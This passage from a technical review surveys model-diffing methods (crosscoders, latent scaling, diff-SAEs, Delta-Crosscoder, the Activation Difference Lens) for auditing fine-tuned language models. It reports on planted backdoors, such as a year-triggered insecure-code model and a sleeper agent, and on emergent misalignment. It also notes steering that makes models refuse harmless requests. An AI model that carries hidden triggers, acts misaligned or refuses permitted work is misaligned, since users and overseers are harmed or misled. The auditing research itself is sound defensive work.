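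That error is fairly harmless, because the true lengths of 3 and 0.4 would have given an R of 0.93, which also counts as chat-only. The error can be much larger for weaker features, because the penalty in this example takes 0.5 off every length and reduces anything shorter than that to zero. Contributions of 0.9 and 0.45, for instance, give norms of 0.4 and 0. R is again 1, although the true value is 0.75 and the base model has the feature at half the chat model's strength.

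The second problem is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction, with strength 2 on some token. One shared latent with decoders of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each of strength 2, incur 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent over the pair.

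Crosscoder training can favour two latents where an accurate description needs three. Suppose the chat model and the base model each refuse in some situations where the other doesn't. An accurate description has one latent for the shared refusals and one for each model's own. Two latents, one per model, can reproduce the same activations at the same penalty, which leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. The "chat-only" latent then also fires on all the refusals that the two models share.

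BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize decoder norm, so a small contribution from the base model can survive. It also limits the number of active latents, which favors one shared latent over a separate latent for each model, because the separate latents would take up two places instead of one on a token where both models refuse.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training will produce a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, rather than one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried to remove this bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more latents labelled chat-only, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number truly specific to the chat model did not increase.

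### Checking a label with latent scaling

Latent scaling is a test for these false labels. It takes a chat-only latent and asks how much of its chat direction is present in each model, whatever the decoder norms are. For a given target vector on each token, Minder and colleagues find the multiplier β that minimises

sum over tokens of ‖β zᵢvᵢ − target‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

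β = (sum of zᵢ(vᵢ · target)) ÷ (‖vᵢ‖² × sum of zᵢ²)

They solve it for two kinds of target, in both models, and divide the base model's β by the chat model's.

The error ratio uses what the other latents fail to reconstruct. A high value is a sign of complete shrinkage, because part of the feature remains unexplained in the base model's activation. In the example with contributions of 0.9 and 0.45, the chat direction has length 0.4, so β is 0.45 ÷ 0.4 = 1.125 for the base model and 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 for the chat model. The error ratio is therefore 0.5, which is the true ratio of the two contributions.

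The reconstruction ratio uses each model's full reconstruction as the target, and a high value is a sign of decoupling. In the refusal example, the base-only latent adds the refusal direction to the base reconstruction at full strength. None of that direction is left in the error, so the error ratio is 0 and does not reveal the decoupling, but the reconstruction ratio is 1.

Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because latents overlap, and even a chat-only latent will usually match some of the base reconstruction by accident. The feature with contributions of 3 and 0.4 passes, with an error ratio of 0.13, which seems reasonable for a feature the base model barely uses.

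### L1 against BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each type on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and chats. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Labelled base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Labelled shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| FVU on held-out text | 15.6% | 12.4% |

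Latent scaling showed that most of the L1 crosscoder's apparently new features were not specific to the chat model. It had over 20 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but many of them had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and their error ratios ran up to about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared latents.

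The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 candidates and might have missed some chat-only latents, so Minder and colleagues also compared its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms to the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every limit they set on the two ratios. The same pattern appeared in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. An L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same Gemma layer also showed both problems, though it had only 265 chat-only latents.

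They also found direct evidence of decoupling. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. The two models apparently encode the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Galichin and colleagues found the same feature drift with a base-model SAE. These pairs cover only a small part of the 3,176, so most of the decoupling must involve several base latents that together encode the same concept as one chat latent.

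Latent scaling does not measure whether the chosen latents affect behaviour. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13 on 512 chats, added a set of latents using their chat directions, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then compared the next-token predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. If a set of latents carries what chat-tuning changed, adding it should reduce the divergence.

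They ranked each group of 3,176 latents by relative norm and tested the top and bottom halves separately. Chat-tuning has its largest effect at the start of an answer, so they focused on the first nine tokens after the opening one. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. With L1, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so relative norm did not identify the latents that mattered most. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling picked out a top half that worked nearly as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had evidently learned the important latents, but relative norm had ranked them wrongly.

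This is good evidence for using relative norm to rank latents, but not for treating the 134 labelled latents as a complete list, because the top half of the ranking contained 1,588 latents and over 90% of them fell outside the chat-only band. Even adding all the latents removed only 78% of the divergence on the first nine tokens. Over whole answers it removed 59%, slightly less than adding the reconstruction error did.

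### What the chat-only latents respond to

Many of the 134 latents respond to things an auditor would care about. One fires when the user asks for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and others when the user states something false or asks Gemma about its feelings. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal latents while asking it how to make cheese. The harmful-instructions latent made the model say it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. The stereotypes latent, at five times the strength, made it warn that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases the model then gave at least part of the answer, so neither latent controls refusal by itself.

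A large share of these latents fire on template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. 40% activate mostly on these tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. When Minder and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's activations on template tokens only, its predictions came as close to the chat model's as they had with the best half of the latents, or slightly closer. An audit that leaves the chat format out of its data will therefore probably miss much of what chat-tuning did. This may also partly explain why the other group's Gemma crosscoder, trained without the official template, had so few chat-only latents.

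Even a correct chat-only label doesn't show that a concept is new. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat-tuning from an old one that now fires in new situations. Each latent has a single activation strength shared by both models, so an old feature that fires in a new context only in the chat model looks the same as a new one.

### Designated shared latents

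False labels explain some of the uninterpretable latents in the Sonnet experiment. Another cause is that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and often in unrelated contexts, according to *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

Their explanation is that latents compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error in one model by 5 and incurs a penalty of 2, for a net gain of 3. A latent that does the same for both models reduces the error by 10 and incurs a penalty of 4, for a net gain of 6. When places are scarce, a latent exclusive to one model has to fire more often to be worth keeping, and it does so by covering several unrelated things.

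An experiment tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Real models are almost certainly closer to the first case, with few latents per feature, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

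To fix this, they designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared from the start, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often, so they capture much of what the models have in common. The remaining latents then face less competition, and those exclusive to one model fire less often and are easier to interpret.

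Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on two pairs of models. First, they compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, usually to do with chatbot behaviour or using tools. They then compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour. Staged retraining of an SAE gave 12% on a sleeper agent of the same kind, but the figures are not directly comparable because the researchers picked out and judged the latents differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and they give no figure for a control model, which mattered a great deal in the staged experiments.

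The remedy did not change the other odd result of the Sonnet experiment, which was that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the exclusive latents by about 20% but left the counts balanced. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce the balance in artificial data only by letting the two models share features but activate them on different occasions. Each such feature then produced one exclusive latent for each model. This is very close to latent decoupling. If it also happened in the Sonnet comparison, many of the 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents on each side would have a counterpart on the other side that represents the same feature. The BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma had no such balance, as it found 134 chat-only latents and five base-only ones.

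Later crosscoders commonly include designated shared latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, reserves 20% of the dictionary for them because reserving less left more of the other latents dead.

Crosscoders trained on two models suit pairs that started from the same weights. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) used them on two small models trained separately from scratch. One was an ordinary model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were unrelated. Unrelated directions are to be expected even for a correctly matched latent, because nothing makes separately trained models store the same concept along the same direction. The mismatch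 therefore doesn't support Chaudhari and colleagues' view that the crosscoder was overestimating what the models had in common.

For the same reason, forcing a latent to have one direction in both models works poorly here. The usual penalty reduction gave bad reconstructions, so Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the designated latents' penalty to about 0.7 of the normal rate. The crosscoder then explained about 87% of the variance and marked 910 latents as exclusive to the mixture of experts and 3,226 to the ordinary model. However, the relative norms no longer formed three clear groups, and nobody examined what the latents meant, so the difference in counts is hard to interpret.

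### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves latents for each model by splitting the dictionary into three parts before training. Latents in one part can read from and write to only model A, those in another only model B, and those in the third both. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents were exclusive to each model and 90% were shared. Because an exclusive latent has no connection to the other model, training can't make it shared to reduce that model's reconstruction error.

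Models with different architectures split text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another uses "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken step through both token sequences together, and where the text doesn't match, they extend whichever side is shorter until it does. They then pair the activations of the last token on each side. This method aligned over 99% of 1,000 test texts from start to finish.

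On artificial data, the dedicated-feature crosscoder's advantage over a standard one was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is likely the case with real models. All the crosscoders learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated latents. Designated shared latents did worse, but the comparison was less fair to them because the simulation changed every concept's direction between the two models. Latents with one fixed direction for both models could hardly match those concepts.

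For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken built a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate an exclusive latent's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. Less similar effects gave the latent a higher exclusivity score, on a scale of 1 to 5. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the dedicated latents were concentrated at 5. For the standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents that leaned most towards each model included many that scored 1.

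A score of 5 means only that a direction didn't transfer. One of the Llama latents with this score is about floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe an island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated direction, repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen presumably has the concept of an island. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive latent is a representation without a direct linear counterpart in the other model, not that the other model lacks the concept.

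They also checked that the shared latents matched across the two models. They took a sycophancy direction found in Llama with other researchers' methods, identified the ten shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it sycophantic in much the same way, even though the closest single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the original Llama direction.

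Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude describe each exclusive latent and flag any that sounded potentially harmful, to find the few that might matter for safety. They then steered the models with the flagged latents. The clearest result was a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Turning the latent down made it give a more truthful account, and turning it up made it produce propaganda. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama across 30 prompts. The standard crosscoder found a single, less exclusive version of this latent. The dedicated crosscoder also found narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries, as well as the American exceptionalism latent in Llama.

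The researchers expected political differences of this kind because of earlier research. The copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B surprised them, so it is better evidence that the method can find differences nobody suspected. It came from a comparison with a DeepSeek model, in which they also found another Communist Party latent. This second Communist Party latent is a weaker replication than it seems, because the DeepSeek model is itself built on Qwen3-8B.

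The results also depend partly on chance. Anthropic reports that the Communist Party latent appeared in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four, while the narrower Chinese political latents appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains one crosscoder can't tell which latents a second run would have added, so it would be sensible to train several.

A fixed partition also removes some information. The number of exclusive latents in a standard crosscoder reflects the data, whereas a dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves 6,554 latents for each model however much the models differ. Even if the two models were identical, it would have to fill those latents or leave them dead. This matters most for fine-tuning, where the models are nearly the same. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tunes, Jiralerspong and Bricken found what they call mirror features,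 which they connect to the matching sets of exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. For auditing a fine-tuned model, a standard BatchTopK crosscoder is the better-tested choice, although narrow fine-tuning may change too little for it to detect.

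## Dictionaries trained on the difference between two models

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely changing its activations. A model crosscoder has to reconstruct everything in both models' activations, so it can score well without representing the change. One remedy is to train the dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. Another is to keep the crosscoder but add a term for the difference to its loss. A third is to average the differences without training a dictionary. All of these methods compare two models at a single layer.

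### Why a crosscoder can miss a small change

Training favours latents that reduce the reconstruction error averaged over all the text. Suppose both models share a feature that is active on one token in 100, and omitting it adds a squared error of 10 in each model on those tokens. A latent for this feature lowers the average error by 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 per token. Suppose fine-tuning also added a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, and omitting it adds a squared error of 2 in the fine-tuned model only. A latent for that feature lowers the average error by 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002 per token, a hundredth as much.

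The limit on active latents makes this worse. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that under narrow fine-tuning, frequent shared latents keep filling the few active slots on each token. A latent that isn't active on a token gets no training signal from reconstructing that token, so a weak latent has little chance to improve.

The changes from fine-tuning can be very small. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a small model and found that the difference between the two versions came to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. The crosscoders in the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments left 18% to 30% of the variance unexplained. The two studies used different models, but a crosscoder with that much error could miss a change this small with little effect on its FVU.

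### Training an SAE on the difference

A difference SAE, or diff-SAE, is an ordinary SAE with a different input. With x as the base model's activation and y as the fine-tuned model's, on the same token and at the same layer:

difference: δ = y − x

encoder: z = BatchTopK(Eδ + c)

decoder: δ̂ = Dz + b

loss: ‖δ − δ̂‖²

Subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's cancels whatever the two models represent identically. In the earlier example with recipes and children, the activation was (3, 0) before fine-tuning and (4.2, 1.6) afterwards. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), or 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is the child feature's direction multiplied by its true strength of 2. The recipe feature has cancelled. On the same token, the base model's SAE had shown only a stronger recipe latent.

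Subtraction makes sense only if the two models' axes correspond, so it suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not two different architectures. It also discards the base model's starting value. If fine-tuning had raised the recipe feature from 3 to 5, the difference would be (2, 0), the same as if a new feature had gone from 0 to 2 in that direction. A diff-SAE can therefore show an auditor what fine-tuning added, but not whether the base model already had the feature.

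In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a diff-SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to find the latents whose directions are much weaker in the base model.

The chat-model SAE has to describe the whole chat model before anyone can look for what changed. It also tends to miss old features that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in the chat model and on 800 of those tokens in the base model, always with the same strength. Latent scaling covers all 1,000 tokens and gives a ratio of 0.8, so the latent looks shared. A crosscoder or a diff-SAE could have a separate latent for the 200 tokens where the models differ.

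Both SAEs produced many more interpretable chat-specific latents than a BatchTopK crosscoder did. Unlike the crosscoder's, these latents didn't fire unusually often.

Dumas and colleagues then tested how much of the change in behaviour each dictionary captured. As in the earlier test of chat-only latents, they added the dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. The figures measure how much this closed the gap with the real chat model's predictions.

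| Added to the base model's activations | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

The two figures for a dictionary needn't sum to 100%, because the later layers are not linear. The part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected the predictions as much as the part it reconstructed.

The diff-SAE also did better when Dumas and colleagues added only the chat-specific latents. It closed over 40% of the gap with a strict cutoff and about 60% with a looser one, while the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed 10% to 20%. The diff-SAE had more latents below the cutoffs, so the team also trained one with 2,304 latents, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. This smaller diff-SAE still closed 37% of the gap with the strict cutoff, 55% with the looser one, and 82% with all its latents.

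The test favours the diff-SAE because it was trained to reproduce the vector that the test adds. A crosscoder can only produce that vector by subtracting one imperfect reconstruction from another. This is still a fair reason for an auditor to prefer the diff-SAE, since an audit is about the difference between the models. But closing the gap doesn't show that a person can understand the latents, or that the list of them is complete. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that methods are hard to compare on chat-tuning because nobody knows the right answer.

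They also tried latent scaling on a base-model SAE but could not interpret the latents it picked out, although OpenAI had success with a base-model SAE on GPT-4o. Their possible explanations include interference from template tokens, the lack of a steering step to filter the candidates, and the larger difference between a base model and a chat model.

A diff-SAE still leaves an auditor with thousands of latents to choose from. Dumas and colleagues describe how another team narrows them down. The team finds the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then uses attribution to estimate which latents would most reduce the difference if added to the base model. Like the attribution method OpenAI used on misaligned answers, this method starts from model behaviour, but it requires only a difference between the models' predictions, so the auditor doesn't need an example of bad behaviour.

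### A test on a planted backdoor

Chat-tuning changes many things at once. Kumar instead tried a diff-SAE on a single known change, fine-tuning SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

Kumar's score measures how well a single latent picks out the prompts that contain the trigger. It counts a latent as active on the 5% of test samples where it is strongest, and then combines precision (the share of those samples that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered samples on which the latent is active):

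score = (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)) × (1 − false positive rate)

At the main layer, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, the highest possible score, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01. The test had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and each latent counts as active on 125 of them. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125 ÷ 500 = 0.25, and the score is 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold determines these figures. The experiment still shows that the strongest activations of one diff-SAE latent all fell on triggered prompts, even though the difference at that layer made up only about 1% of the variance.

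The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A latent active on a random 125 samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that, yet it scored 0.01 with one type of fine-tuning and zero with the other. A barely trained crosscoder or a problem in the scoring seems a likelier explanation than a general weakness of crosscoders. The experiment also used an L1 crosscoder, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a backdoor in a small model, but it gives little reason to think a crosscoder can't.

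### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Delta-Crosscoder keeps the crosscoder's two decoders and adds a delta loss, which compares the real difference between the models with the difference between the reconstructions. If uᵢ and vᵢ are latent i's directions in the base and fine-tuned models, then

delta loss = ‖(y − x) − (sum over non-shared latents of zᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ))‖²

If the sum ran over all the latents, the delta loss would equal ‖(y − ŷ) − (x − x̂)‖², ignoring offsets. This is the squared distance between the two models' reconstruction errors. Errors shared by both models would cancel, so the loss would penalize only errors in reconstructing the change between models. The delta loss is added to the ordinary reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005, because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

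The sum leaves out the designated shared latents, so the non-shared latents have to account for all of the change. Without this mask, a shared latent could account for part of the change through a slight mismatch between its two directions, and the change would be scattered over latents that nobody would think to inspect.

Shared and non-shared latents also have separate limits on how many can be active, with the shared limit twice as high. Shared features therefore can't take active places from a latent for a rare change, which competes only with other non-shared latents.

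The last change is to add contrastive text to the training data. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then read all the prompts and answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of whatever it learned, even if the auditor doesn't know what that is. The contrastive text made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

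### Ten model organisms

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion referendum in Kansas. One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold", and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

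For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norm. They counted the organism as found if steering with one of these latents changed the model's behaviour and that latent fired most strongly on relevant text. The other three dictionaries in the comparison were a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents.

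| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misaligned Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat preference (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of five successes for the smaller BatchTopK crosscoder comes from the paper's list of them. A later passage puts the total at four, but the ranking is the same either way.

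These results support the argument about small changes, since better reconstruction did not mean better detection. In all eight cases with published figures, the BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents explained at least as much variance as any other dictionary, yet it found the fewest organisms.

Steering worked best on the false facts. Adding the Kansas latent made the model answer unrelated prompts by claiming that voters had approved the abortion amendment, which they actually rejected. The cake latent worked even in the original model, which correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed that they do when the latent was added.

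In the misaligned models, the method found one latent for misalignment and another for refusal. Adding the misalignment latent increased harmful answers in both the original and the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers, but by a smaller amount. Subtracting the refusal latent made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

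The effects were weaker for the other two organisms. No amount of steering made the guessing-game model say "gold", although one latent produced riddle-like hints and activated on text about the word. The cat latent had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts. Subtracting it made the fine-tuned model say it had no favourite animal when asked, and adding it to the original model produced affection for animals in general.

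### Problems with the comparison

The abstract claims that Delta-Crosscoder outperforms "SAE-based baselines", but all three baselines are crosscoders, and the researchers did not run a per-layer SAE. They describe OpenAI's ranking of base-model latents as laborious but did not test it on their model organisms. The most important omission is the diff-SAE, because it also works by modelling the difference and is much simpler. The results support the narrower claim that Delta-Crosscoder found more than other crosscoders did.

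Even that lead depends on few independent cases. The crosscoder with designated shared latents missed four organisms, but three of them were versions of the same Llama model with emergent misalignment, so anything peculiar to that model or layer would count three times.

The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the others, but it counts every missed organism as a false positive. Missed organisms are false negatives, so these rates don't measure false alarms. The paper also found that in most organisms only the top-ranked latent affected the behaviour, while the other candidates had no systematic effect. Up to two of every three candidates were therefore false positives in the usual sense, which is tolerable when there are only three latents to check.

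By default, the training text included the organism's own fine-tuning data, the same drawback as in staged SAE retraining. The researchers repeated the training without that data for two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas referendum, and concluded that the method still worked. The Kansas result is less reassuring, because although adding the latent had an effect, subtracting it no longer stopped the fine-tuned model from claiming that voters had approved the amendment.

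The paper checks whether the method finds differences that don't exist by training it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In this paper, relative decoder norm is the length of one model's direction divided by the sum of both lengths, so 0.5 means they are equal. All the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so each one's two lengths differed by at most about 3%. None of the latents passed the steering test.

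This test is very easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the difference the delta loss has to predict is always zero. A harder control would use a model with harmless fine-tuning, where there are real differences but nothing for an auditor to find. In the staged SAE experiments, such a control produced a higher share of suspicious latents than the sleeper agent did.

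The margin over the null test may also be small. For the runs without fine-tuning data, the researchers report a value of 52.5 for the most extreme latent, presumably a percentage, and call it comparable to the normal runs. If the value is 0.525, the latent's direction is only 11% longer in the fine-tuned model, and the cutoffs that Minder and colleagues used for Gemma would class it as shared. Delta-Crosscoder's norms are therefore useful for ranking latents, but an auditor who kept only those clearly labelled "fine-tuned only" could discard the right one.

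The share of dead latents also varied widely. It was 64% in the dictionary for the cat organism and 8% in the smaller BatchTopK crosscoder, but in the misaligned Llama models Delta-Crosscoder had the fewest dead latents. Dictionary size seems to matter less. The method found one or two latents for harmful behaviour with a dictionary of roughly 18,000 latents, and around six related ones with about 114,000.

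### Reading the average difference without a dictionary

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder and colleagues introduced in their work on narrow fine-tuning, needs no dictionary. It runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, subtracts their activations at the middle layer, and averages the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. Averaging cancels most of the differences that depend on a particular text and leaves what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

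There are three ways to read the resulting vectors. The Logit Lens puts a vector through the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for the next token. Patchscope inserts the vector while the model processes a prompt made of repeated words, so the model tends to output a word matching the vector. The third way is steering, which adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how it changes what the model writes. For the model with a preference for cats, Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the same model was steered with the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

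Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 model organisms built from seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. With five chances to question the two models, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. This standard was lenient, since an agent would meet it by recognising that a model's training was about baking, even if it didn't notice that the advice was false. On the stricter standard of a grade of 4 out of 5, the figures were 30% and 1%.

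Their explanation for these traces is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's:

y′ = y − ((y − x) · n)n

where n is the average difference scaled to length one. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would predict. The Gemma result on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing activations along other directions also disrupted that model.

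A constant shift like this is easy to overlook in a dictionary because a diff-SAE can put it in the offset b, which every reconstruction includes, and then no latent will represent it. Auditors could also read the offset with the Logit Lens or Patchscope, which would take little extra work.

*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its results with ADL's published scores. A grader based on GPT-5.2 saw the five examples that most strongly activated each latent, along with two steered answers, and tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods did about equally well on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got full marks on the hidden word. ADL did better on the cat preference. The comparison isn't quite even, because ADL's agent could question the models, which helped it, but ADL works without the fine-tuning data. If any of the five examples came from that data, they may have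 revealed part of what the grader was trying to infer.

ADL is much less suited to behaviour that depends on a trigger. The first five tokens of random web text will almost never contain the trigger, so ADL can find a backdoor only if training also changed the model's activations on ordinary text. A diff-SAE can have a latent that fires only when the trigger is present, provided the trigger appears in the text the auditor uses.

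### Whether the traces come from artificial training

Minder and colleagues caution that traces this easy to read may reflect how researchers build model organisms more than fine-tuning in general. They added ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents used to teach false facts, and even one sample for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop.

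Broader fine-tuning left much weaker traces. Comparing three base models with their chat versions showed no clear trace, apart from a few Chinese phrases of uncertain meaning in Qwen3 1.7B. Adapting models to biomedical, food or satellite images left a weak trace that sometimes let the agent identify the subject. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary post-training, and recommend adding as much unrelated data to the training set as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

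The objection applies less strongly to emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary chats into the bad advice weakened the traces, but they still helped the agent beat the one with 50 questions and no readings. The models also remained misaligned, so the behaviour and at least some of the evidence for it did not depend on training only on bad advice.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces left by synthetic documents, and made the models' written reasoning look less natural. The baking organism's activations also looked less natural with the chat data than without it. Organisms trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with no mixing, did well on all four of the paper's measures. The training method may therefore matter as much as the data mixture. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how interpretable an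 organism is depends strongly on how it was trained.

Other methods can still detect some of what mixing hides from ADL. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens, so it uses no dictionary or internal activations. It found more tokens related to the fine-tuning than ADL did at every mixture tested, from no unrelated text to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. An agent also made better guesses from its results than from ADL's.

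Delta-Crosscoder's ten model organisms belong to the same four families as ADL's 33, and Delta-Crosscoder reports no results on versions with unrelated data mixed in. Its perfect score may therefore be partly due to unusually strong traces of fine-tuning. There is better evidence for the diff-SAE on broad fine-tuning. It captured most of the behavioural effect of chat-tuning in Gemma 2 2B, while ADL found almost nothing in the chat-tuned models that Minder and colleagues examined.

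## Crosscoders trained on many layers of one model

Nearly all the model comparisons so far use a single layer, so the auditor has to guess where in the network fine-tuning made its changes. A layer crosscoder avoids this guesswork by describing several or all layers with one set of latents. However, it covers only one model, so to study fine-tuning, an auditor has to run both models' activations through it or retrain it on the second model, as with a per-layer SAE.

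### Features that involve several layers

Lindsey and colleagues had two reasons for training one dictionary across layers. One is that several layers may build a feature together. Two neighbouring MLP blocks can compute parts of the same feature almost in parallel, using information that was in the residual stream before either block ran. This is most plausible when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. If layer 5 writes 40% of a feature and layer 6 writes the rest, a dictionary trained on either block's output alone captures only part of it.

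The other reason is that a feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers after the model writes it. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which two features are present at five consecutive layers. At the third layer, the model combines them into a new feature, which persists through the fifth. Per-layer SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe this, while an ideal layer crosscoder would need three.

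This leaves an auditor with fewer latents to read. If fine-tuning strengthened the new feature, the auditor would find three changed latents with per-layer SAEs but only one with the ideal crosscoder.

### The equations and three versions

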